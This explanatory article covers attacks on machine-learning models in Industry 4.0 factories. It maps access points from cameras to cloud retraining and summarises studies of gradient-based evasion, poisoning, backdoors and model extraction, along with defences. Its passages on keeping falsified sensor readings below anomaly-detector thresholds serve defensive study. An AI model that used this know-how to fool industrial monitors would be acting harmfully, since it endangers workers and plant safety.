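# Why machine learning in Industry 4.0 is exposed to attacks on trade secrets, production and physical safety

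## What does machine learning do in a modern factory?

Industry 4.0 is manufacturing in which machines, products and software exchange data over networks and use it to run production with less human intervention. A team of scientists in Germany coined the name while drafting a high-tech strategy for the government. The "four" refers to a fourth industrial revolution, after those brought by steam, the conveyor belt and the computer. *Industrie 4.0*, from Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs, gives the example of components that order their own repair when needed. Such a factory relies on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data without a programmer writing every rule, for much of its judgement, such as deciding whether a bearing is wearing out, whether a weld is sound or how far to open a valve.

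Factories have changed in ways that affect security, although critics call "Industry 4.0" a marketing slogan and definitions of it differ. Manufacturers fitted networked sensors to their machines and moved much of the analysis elsewhere. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, describe a chain that runs from "edge" computers beside the machine, which respond fastest, through a "fog" layer to the cloud, where storage and computing power are plentiful.

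Sending data this way requires connecting networks that used to be separate. Engineers distinguish operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Chigullapally and colleagues point out that many control networks are old and were built without encryption or intrusion detection because their designers expected them to stay isolated. If a link that carries production data to an office or cloud service is built carelessly, an intruder may be able to use it to reach the control network.

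### A control loop without machine learning

A chemical company might make resin in a vessel. The reaction gives off heat, so cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel. A sensor measures the temperature and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment by fixed, programmed rules. If the target is 80 °C, the rule might be to hold the water valve 40% open at the target, plus 5 percentage points for every degree above it. At 83 °C the PLC opens the valve to 55%, the vessel cools, and the next reading starts the cycle again. (Real controllers usually also account for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing.) An operator watches the temperature on a screen and can change the target or work the valve by hand. Sensors, controllers, networks and screens together make up the plant's industrial control system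 (ICS).

A separate safety instrumented system brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own temperature sensor, logic and valves. If the vessel reaches, say, 110 °C, the system cuts off the feed of raw material and turns the cooling full on, whatever the PLC is doing. Engineers keep this system apart from the control loop so that one broken part or one wrong reading cannot disable both.

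None of this needs machine learning, but a company might add a model that checks the readings for early signs of trouble, or one that sets a better target temperature for each batch. The monitoring model displays a message on a screen, while the temperature model changes what the valve does, so its mistakes reach the vessel much sooner.

### Where the models sit

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, a map that stacks equipment in levels from the physical process up to the head office. It is the frame for CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, and whose recommendations belong with the defences. The agencies place these uses of AI at each level:

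| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI listed by CISA and partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the data on which models train |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar controllers | Small, ready-trained models in some newer controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the supervisory systems for one process or line | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
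| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems; historians, which are databases of past readings | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

Predictive models are typical at levels 0 to 3. Large language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners list established and potential uses together, so the table doesn't show how common each use is.

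The level roughly indicates how many checks there are between a wrong output and a moving machine. At level 1, the PLC's own limits may be the only check, while a maintenance forecast at level 3 normally needs a planner's approval. The level is only a rough guide because some products span more than one. For example, some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a device on the factory floor may depend on its vendor's servers.

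### The main uses

A *fault diagnosis model* uses sensor data to identify which fault, if any, a process or machine has. Chigullapally and colleagues report that one such model, T4PdM, reached 99.98% accuracy on one public set of recordings from rotating machines and 98% on another. Both sets come from laboratory test rigs, which are less noisy than a working plant. When there are too few examples of failure to learn from, engineers often use an *anomaly detector*, which learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the data departs from it.

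*Visual inspection* models look for defects in camera images. A maker of disposable lighters replaced manual checks with a model that finds surface cracks and misaligned parts as the lighters pass the camera. *Predictive maintenance* models estimate when a machine will fail, so a crew can repair it first. One model learned from three years of readings from industrial presses (motor current and speed, oil level, pressure and temperature) and predicted failures up to a month ahead.

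A *soft sensor* uses quantities that are easy to measure to estimate one that is hard to measure. In the resin vessel, it might calculate how far the reaction has gone using temperature, pressure and flow, without waiting for a laboratory sample.

In *learned control*, a model adjusts the process itself. For example, it can tune injection pressure to reduce rejects or welding temperature to strengthen joints, according to *AI in manufacturing*, an OECD overview of the technology in European industry. Such models often learn by trial and error. Because errors on real equipment are expensive, developers tend to train the models in simulation, which never quite matches the plant.

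*Robot guidance* covers using cameras to pick parts out of a bin and steering a robot arm around the people working beside it. Newer vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The OECD also lists systems that detect a person near heavy machinery and switch the machine off. These systems rely on the model to protect people, so failing to detect a person is far more serious than missing a scratch on a product.

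*Language-model assistants* search manuals and maintenance logs, where technicians may have described the same broken pump in different ways. They can also draft reports or control code. Some companies build them into agents, software that can also start actions on its own.

### How many factories use it

In 2024, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used some form of AI, according to survey figures that the OECD analyses. Only about a quarter of those, or 2.8% of all manufacturers, used it to optimise production processes, a category that includes maintenance, quality control and robots. The share using AI for this purpose was higher in petroleum (10.7%) and pharmaceuticals (7.6%), industries where a process upset can be dangerous and recipes are worth stealing. The most common AI technology was text mining, which has little to do with the factory floor.

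These figures are two years old and probably too low by now, since *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, from data.europa.eu, shows that AI use across all EU businesses rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. The newest official figure for manufacturing is from China, where a state research centre put the adoption of AI in key manufacturing uses at 34.2% in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points on the year before, according to Ma and Wang's (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*. Among larger Chinese manufacturers, 10.6% used large AI models.

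In Germany, 59% of industrial companies use AI, according to a survey by the ifo economic research institute reported in osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business Sector*. That figure may well include companies that use AI only in their sales offices. In the United States, the software vendor Digit found from Census Bureau data that 87% of manufacturing facilities still don't use AI, according to *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same census survey, finds that manufacturing lags behind other sectors and that even firms with AI are less likely to use it in production than in most other functions.

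Manufacturers that use AI often do not use it in production. Those that do have usually bought at least part of the system from a supplier. Fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers had developed AI in-house in 2024.

### How a model learns, and how an attacker can interfere

A *model* is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output, and its *parameters* are the numbers inside the rule. Here is a toy fault diagnosis model for a bearing:

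score = 2 × vibration (in mm/s) + 0.1 × temperature rise (in °C)

The model reports a fault if the score is above 10. A vibration of 4 and a temperature rise of 30 give a score of 2 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 11, so the model reports a fault. The parameters are the weights 2 and 0.1 and the threshold of 10.

Nobody has to choose these numbers by hand. In *training*, a program starts from arbitrary parameters, runs the model on past readings that engineers have labelled "healthy" or "faulty", and measures how wrong the answers are. It then needs to know which way to move each parameter. The *gradient* gives this: it is the list of rates at which a result changes when each quantity behind it changes slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step against the gradient of the error,

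new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient,

and repeats until the error stops falling. *Inference* is the later, everyday use of the finished model on new readings, usually with the parameters fixed.

Gradients also exist for the inputs, and attackers care about those. In the toy model, the score changes by 2 for each mm/s of vibration and by 0.1 for each degree of temperature. Lowering the vibration reading by 0.5 mm/s brings the score down to 10, so the model no longer reports a fault even though the bearing is just as worn. Changing the temperature reading alone would require a 10 °C shift for the same result. A real neural network can have millions of parameters and a different gradient at every input, but standard software computes the gradient almost instantly.

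That small change to the reading is an example of *evasion*, which means altering a model's input at the time of use so that its output is wrong. *Poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from, for instance by labelling worn bearings healthy. A *backdoor* is behaviour hidden in a model by someone who chooses a trigger for it. It appears only when that trigger is present, so ordinary tests can miss it. *Model extraction* copies a model's behaviour or parameters by observing its answers. If the toy model displayed its score, two well-chosen readings would reveal both multipliers. Language models are also exposed to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

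Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients directly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has access only to inputs and outputs, and must estimate the rest or build a substitute model.

### Safety and security

Plant engineers need to distinguish security from safety, although German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both. *Security* protects information and systems. It usually covers confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (people can get it when they need it). CISA and its partners adopt the US standards institute's definition of *safety* as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. *Functional safety* is the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection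 systems working correctly, and the agencies mean functional safety when they write "safety" alone.

A factory can have a safety problem without an attacker, such as a corroded relief valve, or a security problem that endangers nobody, such as a stolen recipe. Safety and security can also conflict. An IT department will want to disconnect a suspicious computer at once, but that could be dangerous if the computer controls a reactor's cooling.

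An attack on a factory's model can lead to *disclosure*, when a competitor or a foreign state learns a process setting, a design or the model itself. It can also lead to *disruption*, when the plant stops or produces scrap, or to *injury*, when a machine or a process hurts someone. The severity of the harm depends a good deal on the equipment around the model. In the resin plant, a wrong estimate from the soft sensor may ruin a batch. The vessel could overheat and hurt someone only if the safety instrumented system also failed, or if its designers had never set a limit for that danger.

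## How can an attacker reach an industrial model?

An attacker can interfere with a model at any point between the object being measured and the file that stores the model's parameters. Many of these points are outside the factory's computers, and some are outside the factory itself.

One example is a model that inspects disposable lighters, which according to Chigullapally and colleagues belongs to the YOLO family of openly published object detectors. The rest of this example is invented but ordinary. An integrator, a firm that combines equipment from several makers into a working line, installs the system. The integrator starts with a *pretrained* model, which a supplier has trained on general images, and trains it further on photographs of lighters that a labelling firm has marked good or bad. The finished model runs on an edge computer beside the line. Each month the lighter maker sends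 recent images to a cloud service, where it retrains the model jointly with two other lighter makers.

### On the production line

The first point of access is the scene in front of the camera, which an attacker can change without a password. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit still updates, has an entry for "physical environment access", where an attacker influences a model by reaching the place its data comes from. The tools listed there include printed stickers, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs. In the lighter factory, a visitor might have a minute to move a lamp. The supplier of the plastic shells has a much better opportunity, because it ships thousands of objects that the camera will photograph and may want its poor ones to pass inspection.

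An attacker who controls the link between the camera and the computer can also change the image itself, without printing anything or worrying about lighting. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, assumed an attacker "right after the camera" when they made a traffic-sign model misread a stop sign. In a plant, this would take an insider or contractor with access to the cable, or an intruder on the device that receives the images. Radio links make the attack easier. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, point out that wireless traffic between sensors and the equipment they steer gives attackers more places to start.

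The plant network carries the readings onward, and the historian stores them. *IstGPT* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in industrial systems, considers a remote attacker with access to the plant's network and an on-site attacker with access to the field devices. Both know common industrial protocols but not how the plant is configured. Getting in may not be hard. Chigullapally and colleagues note that many connected devices ship with default passwords, and that companies put off security updates because installing them often means stopping the line.

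An attacker who breaks into the historian can alter its readings, but copying them may be just as useful to the attacker. CISA and its partners warn that gathering a company's operating data in one place also helps attackers plan a more precise physical effect. Stealing data can therefore be the first step towards disruption or injury.

### Where the model is trained

The labelling firm decides what the model will count as a defect. It can mark cracked lighters as good, and it sees every photograph, which may show a product not yet on sale. The factory's own quality inspectors have the same power over any labels they supply.

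Retraining gives an attacker this access again every month. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an industrial example. Companies often retrain the detectors that look for attacks on control systems, because a plant's normal readings drift over time. An attacker who controls some sensors during retraining can train the detector to accept the signals that a later attack will produce. The shell supplier might do something similar without using a computer, by changing its parts slightly with each delivery, if the factory adds the new images to the training set without checking the labels carefully.

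A manufacturer that buys a pretrained model has to trust its supplier and anyone else who could have altered it before the integrator downloaded it. Any of them could have added a backdoor. They could also have added ordinary malware, since MITRE notes that some model file formats can run code when a computer opens them.

If the model runs on a cloud service, the provider's staff, other customers and anyone who steals an account can also reach it. If the provider also sells inspection as a service, a rival lighter maker could sign up, send in images and study the answers. If companies train a model together, each partner can reach it too. In *federated learning*, each company trains on its own images and sends only the changes in the parameters to a server, which combines them. The images stay private, but any partner can send in changes that spoil the model for everyone.

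Finally, an attacker can take the stored model file. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) analyses a case from ATLAS in which attackers used valid accounts to enter an internal network, where they found the training data and the model file. The case was not industrial, but a plant's file server could hold the same kinds of files. An attacker with the model file has white-box knowledge and can test an attack offline, where nobody is watching. If the integrator sells the same inspection machine to ten factories, each has a copy of the file, and an attack prepared on one copy may work at the other nine factories.

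In 2018, Khalid and colleagues named four parties who handle a model during its life: the cloud platform, the firm that supplies the model, the manufacturer that builds it into hardware, and the user. Each may or may not be trustworthy, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 situations with at least one bad actor. A factory cannot prepare equally for all fifteen, so it helps to ask what each party could do.

### The access points compared

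In the table, "all three" means disclosure, disruption and injury. "Injury" includes a customer burned by a leaking lighter that passed inspection. For a model that monitors a reactor or detects people near a press, the people injured would be workers. The entries show what an attacker could do from each position, not how often it happens.

| Access point | Who could be there | What they need to know | Possible harm | Break-in to the plant network? |
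|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Visitor, parts supplier, line worker | What the camera sees and roughly what it rejects | Disruption, injury | No |
| Sensor signal | Contractor or insider on site, network intruder | The signal's format | All three | Yes, or hands on the cable |
| Plant network and historian | Network intruder, insider, integrator with remote access | Industrial protocols; what each reading means | All three | Yes |
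| Labels | Labelling firm, quality inspector | Which defects to mislabel | All three | No |
| Retraining loop | Parts supplier, insider, intruder | When the factory retrains, and on what | Disruption, injury | Not if altered parts are enough |
| Pretrained model | Model supplier, integrator, someone who tampers with a download | What the buyer will use it for | All three | No |
| Cloud service | Provider's staff, account thief, another customer | A password, or just how to use the service | Disclosure; all three if they can change the model | No |
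| Partners in shared training | Other manufacturers, including competitors | How the server combines the changes | All three | No |
| Stored model file | Network intruder, technician, owner of the same machine | Where the file is and how to read it | All three | Yes, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

### Attacks from inside and outside the plant network

An *inside* attack requires the ability to read or change data on the plant network or on a device connected to it. An outsider must break in to get that ability, while an insider such as a maintenance technician already has it. An *outside* attack works without it, through a physical part, a label, a purchased model or a cloud account. (Stealing the cloud account is still a break-in, but a break-in somewhere else.)

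An attacker who is already inside usually has options other than attacking the model. In *ProvICS* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, the attacker on a control network can change target values, upload new control logic or fake sensor readings. Such an attacker does not need to fool a model to damage a batch. The intruder might still fool the model to keep an alarm from going off, or might have come to steal it, but the attack on the model would then be in addition to a conventional one.

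The shell supplier has no such alternative. The model is the only part of the plant's software that the supplier can influence, and a firewall cannot block a mark on a piece of plastic. Machine learning therefore gives the supplier a new way to attack the plant, although it might also have tried to get bad parts past a human inspector.

The two are not fully separate. If the cloud service sends a new model to the edge computer every month, whoever controls the cloud account can change a device on the plant network through a connection that the company opened. Malware in a purchased model can do the same. A company that exports historian data for training creates a copy that an intruder can reach from the office network. Because an attack can start outside and end inside, it is useful to ask which barriers it had to cross.

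### How NIST and MITRE classify attacks

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues separates *predictive* AI, which outputs a label or a number, from *generative* AI, which produces text or images. Nearly all the factory models described so far are predictive. The taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen (training or use), then by three other properties.

Attackers target the usual three security properties, except that *privacy* replaces confidentiality and covers the model's parameters as well as personal data. An attack on *integrity* makes the model give the answers the attacker wants.

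Attackers also differ in capability. They may control the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, or they may be able to send queries to the model. Vassilev and colleagues list a sixth capability, "label limit", which is really a restriction, since it means the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

The last property is the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from white-box to black-box. *Grey-box* attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. This is realistic in the lighter factory, because anyone can read in the published account that the system uses YOLO. MITRE lists searching research papers and company blogs among the ways attackers prepare, partly because many organisations train an open design on their own private data.

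Vassilev and colleagues point out that to use a backdoor planted through training data, an attacker has to put the trigger into the training examples and show it to the model again later. Few people have access to both stages. The shell supplier does if the factory retrains the model on images of the supplier's parts, though the supplier would not control the labels.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS follows the course of an attack through 16 *tactics*, which are aims such as gaining first access, stealing data or causing an impact, and lists *techniques* for achieving each one. It distinguishes four kinds of access to a model: sending queries directly, using a product that contains the model, reaching the physical environment, and holding the complete model. It also grades techniques by maturity. "Physical environment access" is graded "demonstrated", while poisoning of training data has the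 higher grade "realized", which means that attackers have used it in actual incidents. The grades cover AI in every sector, so they don't show that anyone has poisoned a factory's model.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) find the NIST scheme hard to use because it sorts attacks by goal before method, so the same attack appears in several places. Tampering with a model, for instance, has three separate identifiers. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, they propose eleven types based on technique alone. Their list is easier for a plant engineer to work through, but it gives less information about attackers' motives.

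### Where industrial cases fit badly

Both classifications allow for physical inputs. Vassilev and colleagues discuss printed glasses frames that fool face recognition and stickers on road signs. The classifications are harder to apply when the input comes from a whole plant or the model's output moves equipment.

Much research on images assumes that an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. If δ is the list of changes to the inputs, the limit is

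‖δ‖∞ = the largest single change ≤ ε,

where ε is small enough that nobody notices. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) argues that this makes little sense for a control system, because nobody can adjust every sensor in a plant at once in perfect coordination. An attacker is more likely to control a few sensors and change them as much as necessary. The suitable limit is then

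‖δ‖₀ = the number of inputs changed ≤ k.

With 50 sensors and k = 2, for example, 48 readings stay correct and may contradict the two false ones. This limit fits an attacker with access to a few field devices. It fits less well for an intruder at the historian, who could alter many stored readings together, or for one behind the lighter camera, where a single link carries every pixel. The right limit depends on the access point, which neither limit specifies.

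Querying a model is also harder in a factory. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a model. An attacker can send that many to a cloud service with a short program. The shell supplier would have to send physical parts past the camera and find out which ones were rejected, which is slow and leaves odd-looking lighters behind.

To cause a particular physical effect, such as damage to equipment, an attacker needs to understand the industrial process as well as the model. "White-box" describes knowledge of the machine learning system only. An attacker may have every parameter of a monitoring model and still not know which valve matters or what the safety instrumented system will do.

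The largest gap is in how the consequences of an attack are described. NIST's goals describe the effect on the model, which can differ from the effect on the plant. If the model that inspects lighters crashes, production may continue with workers checking by eye. If it wrongly rejects every lighter, the line stops even though the model is still fully available. ATLAS has a category for harm outside the AI system, with entries for financial, reputational, societal and user harm and for theft of intellectual property. It has no entry for physical injury or lost production, and its definition of financial harm refers to theft, fraud, forgery and extortion, which hardly covers a ruined batch.

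MITRE's older catalogue for control systems, ATT&CK for ICS, fills part of this gap. It covers what attackers do at levels 0 to 2 of the Purdue model, according to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025). *MITRE ATT&CK* (2023) describes the catalogue as beginning with entry from the IT side, such as through a deceptive email attachment, and ending with physical impacts such as damage to property, denial of control and loss of safety. ATLAS covers attacks on models. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) combines ATLAS with ATT&CK's catalogues for office IT and for control systems because, it argues, none of the three alone covers an attack that enters through IT, blinds a detector and then disturbs a physical process.

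A factory can do the same, but the combined list still leaves out the step between a wrong output and a physical effect.

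## Can altered readings or images make a model miss a fault?

Yes, researchers have made models miss faults in simulated plants and on test equipment, often with changes that an operator would be unlikely to notice. The difficulty depends mainly on how many readings the attacker can change and whether the false readings must also keep the damage going.

### How small changes add up

In the toy bearing model, an attacker could hide a worn bearing by lowering the vibration reading by 0.5 mm/s. Real models have many more inputs, which helps the attacker.

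Suppose a fault diagnosis model reads 52 sensors. Engineers usually *standardise* each reading first by subtracting the sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its readings normally vary. A standardised reading of 1 means one standard deviation above average, whether the sensor measures pressure or temperature. The model multiplies each standardised reading by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and reports a fault if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a real fault has just raised the total to 0.4 above that threshold.

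The attacker lowers each positively weighted reading by 0.1 standard deviations and raises each negatively weighted reading by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 52 changes lower it by 0.52. That is more than the margin of 0.4, so the model no longer reports the fault.

Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out. They typically shift the total by √52 × 0.01 ≈ 0.07, so ordinary sensor noise of this size would almost never hide the fault. An attacker who controls only one sensor would have to shift its reading by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 standard deviations, which somebody might notice, but an attacker who controls four would have to shift each reading by only one standard deviation.

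For *n* inputs with equal weights, well-chosen changes are √*n* times as effective as random ones. The factor is about 7 for 52 sensors and 100 for an image of 10,000 pixels, which helps explain why image models are easy to fool.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) applies the same idea to a neural network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss)

Here x is the list of readings, x′ is the altered list and ε is the largest change allowed to any reading. The *loss* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇loss is its gradient with respect to the readings. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters and reduce the loss, but FGSM uses them to alter the readings and increase it. For the 52-sensor model, the formula gives the changes described above.

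In a neural network the gradient differs from point to point, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one further on. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

x′ᵢ₊₁ = clip(x′ᵢ + α · sign(∇loss at x′ᵢ))

The step size is α. The clip function pulls back any reading that has moved more than ε from its original value.

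### A benchmark on a simulated chemical plant

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) tested these attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used to compare monitoring methods. The data came from 100 simulated runs of each of 28 faults. A model based each prediction on 32 consecutive readings from each of 52 sensors, and the attacker could alter all 1,664 values.

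They trained three kinds of neural network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the readings as one long list, a gated recurrent network (GRU) works through them in order and carries information forward, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis. On unaltered data, the MLP was right 89% of the time, the GRU 91% and the TCN 90%.

Besides FGSM and PGD, Pozdnyakov and colleagues used DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest wrong answer, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. They also tried random noise. The sixth attack is black-box. The attacker records the model's inputs and outputs, trains a copy on them, applies FGSM to the copy and uses the resulting changes against the original model.

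The table gives the accuracy of the TCN without any defence. Attack strength ε is in standard deviations.

| Attack | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 89% | 55% | 47% | 42% |
| FGSM | 57% | 44% | 37% | 31% |
| PGD | 55% | 42% | 36% | 29% |
| FGSM on a copy (black-box) | 62% | 46% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 57% | 48% | 38% | 31% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 58% | 43% | 31% | 19% |

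At the weakest setting, the attacks changed each reading by at most about a sixtieth of its standard deviation. Random noise of that size had almost no effect on accuracy, but the other five attacks cut the model's accuracy by about a third. The MLP's accuracy fell to between 54% and 65%, and the GRU's to between 50% and 71%. The lowest accuracy of any undefended model in the benchmark was 14%, for the GRU under the strongest PGD attack.

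The attack on a copy did nearly as much damage as the white-box attacks. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives little protection against an intruder who can record the readings it receives and its outputs, for instance from the plant's data historian.

The figures may exaggerate the danger to a working plant. Random noise of 0.06 standard deviations cut the TCN's accuracy to 55% and the GRU's to 54%, although the MLP kept 76%. Models that fragile would probably struggle with ordinary sensor noise, so engineers would have to fix them even if nobody attacked. Mistaking one fault for another also lowers accuracy as much as reporting a faulty plant as healthy, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the attacks would have hidden a fault.

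### What the defences cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested five defences and a combination of two of them:

- *Adversarial training* adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data.
- A *defensive autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds the readings before the model receives them, which should remove the attacker's changes.
- *Quantisation* rounds readings to a fixed set of values. If the steps are 0.5 apart, 1.02 and 1.10 both become 1.0, so a small change often disappears.
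- *Gradient regularisation* penalises the model during training if its output changes steeply with its input.
- *Defensive distillation* trains a second model on the softened answers of the first, which leaves an attacker with less useful gradients.
- The combination applies adversarial training to quantised data.

The next table shows the TCN again, with ε = 0.15.

| Defence | No attack | Noise | FGSM | PGD | FGSM on a copy | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
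|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 37% | 36% | 40% | 38% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 74% | 71% | 73% | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 57% | 39% | 42% | 44% | 82% | 77% |
| Regularisation | about 79%* | 78% | 30% | 32% | 44% | 31% | 22% |
| Distillation | about 91%* | 47% | 87% | 81% | 32% | 60% | 32% |
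| Combination | 89% | 78% | 76% | 48% | 74% | 77% | 81% |

*Accuracy under the weakest random noise, ε = 0.015.

Adversarial training worked against all the attacks, but it raised the model's error rate without an attack from 10% to 23%. A plant would have that higher error rate every day, even if it was never attacked. The size of the increase depends on how broad the protection is. When the researchers trained only on FGSM examples with ε = 0.1, accuracy on clean data stayed at 90%, but the model remained vulnerable to attacks with ε = 0.05 or 0.2.

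Quantisation involves a similar trade-off. Rounding to 256 values did not reduce clean accuracy but gave little protection. Rounding to 32 values, as in the table, lowered clean accuracy to 82%, and rounding to four lowered it to 76%.

Distillation protected the model poorly against attacks built on a copy of it. The distilled model kept 87% accuracy when FGSM ran on the model itself but only 32% when FGSM ran on a copy, which was worse than having no defence. Distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the weakness, and the copy gave the attacker a usable gradient. An engineer who tested only the white-box attacks FGSM and PGD would have wrongly concluded that distillation was the best defence.

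The combination lowers accuracy on clean data by one percentage point and resists most of the attacks, so it is the most practical of the six for this plant. But PGD still cuts its accuracy to 48%, and an intruder with the model file could use PGD.

### Changing a single reading

Few attackers can adjust 52 sensors at once. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) let their black-box attacker change only one variable. They chose it using a Jacobian matrix, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. This choice also made the altered sample hard to spot on the simplified plots people use to view data with many variables.

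On the Tennessee Eastman process, the attack succeeded nearly as often as the best white-box method of its type, which changes every variable, and on a steel-plate dataset it succeeded more often. An attacker may therefore need to control only one well-chosen sensor. In the linear example, a single sensor's reading had to change much more than each reading did when all 52 were changed together, so a simple check on each sensor's range or rate of change might catch some of these attacks.

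Zhuo and colleagues also trained classifiers on examples of their own attack. This protected the classifiers and made them more accurate, whereas the broad adversarial training in the later benchmark made its models less accurate. The two results are compatible if broad protection sacrifices much more accuracy than narrow protection, as the FGSM results with a fixed ε also suggest.

### Inspection images

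*Machine Beats Machine* (Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues, 2022) uses 1,194 images of the decorative part of a shaver, taken from a Philips factory in Drachten in the Netherlands. The part touches or nearly touches the user's skin, so a defect could affect safety as well as appearance. Some of the images had been altered with projected gradient descent (PGD).

The researchers proposed a two-layer defence. The first model decides whether somebody has tampered with an image, and the second inspects the part as usual. They tested only the first layer. They described each image in three ways: by the internal output of a pretrained network, a count of the grey levels, and a score of how similar the image is to a plain white one.

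Two classifiers trained on labelled examples could barely tell altered images from clean ones, scoring no higher than 0.03 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). K-means, a clustering method that sorts images into groups without using labels, scored 1 however the images were described. Another clustering method, DBSCAN, misplaced at most one image when it used the similarity score. Clustering would be convenient in a factory because it doesn't need labelled examples, which don't exist for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

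The contrast between the methods is odd because k-means separates two groups with a flat boundary, and logistic regression, one of the classifiers that failed, can learn a flat boundary too. It probably failed more because of how the experiment was set up than because clustering is generally better. Rožanec and colleagues also acknowledge that a person could easily see which images had been altered. A competent attacker would make smaller changes, and it is not known whether the similarity score would still reveal them.

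Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes pixels in an image file, so the study applies to an attacker who can alter images between the camera and the computer. To mislead the model, a parts supplier would need a physical mark that works under the factory's lighting and from the camera's angle, like the printed patches researchers use to mislead robots.

### Does physics protect anomaly detectors?

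An attacker must respect more constraints when altering a plant's sensor readings than when altering an image, because the readings are physically related. If someone freezes the temperature reading of a resin vessel at 80 °C while the vessel heats up, the pressure reading still rises. An anomaly detector that has learned how temperature and pressure vary together can detect the mismatch and raise an alarm.

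Many such detectors use an autoencoder trained only on normal data. It rebuilds the *n* current readings, and the detector computes the average squared error,

error = (1/n) × Σ (reading − rebuilt reading)²,

and raises an alarm if the error stays above a threshold. Normal readings follow patterns that the autoencoder has learned, so their error is small.

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built detectors that predict the readings of critical sensors in the Tennessee Eastman process from the plant's other sensors. The attacker had complete knowledge and could falsify a limited number of sensors. By keeping every false reading within a threshold of its prediction, the attacker could shift critical readings, such as reactor pressure, without an alarm. Neural networks were often easier to deceive than simple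 linear models. The researchers reduced the attack's effect by tightening the threshold on the most exposed sensor and loosening it on the least exposed, which kept the total number of false alarms about the same.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, came to the opposite conclusion, that a detector can be hard to fool. They used recordings from SWaT, a room-sized water treatment plant built for security research in Singapore. In one recorded attack, a false water level makes the controller drain a tank too far. When the detector monitored only that level, the researchers found a false signal that would still empty the tank without raising an alarm. When they added a second reading to the detector, they found only signals that no longer emptied the tank. For some other attacks, monitoring one reading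 was enough to prevent such evasion. When they limited changes to 0.05 on the scaled readings, every attempt failed.

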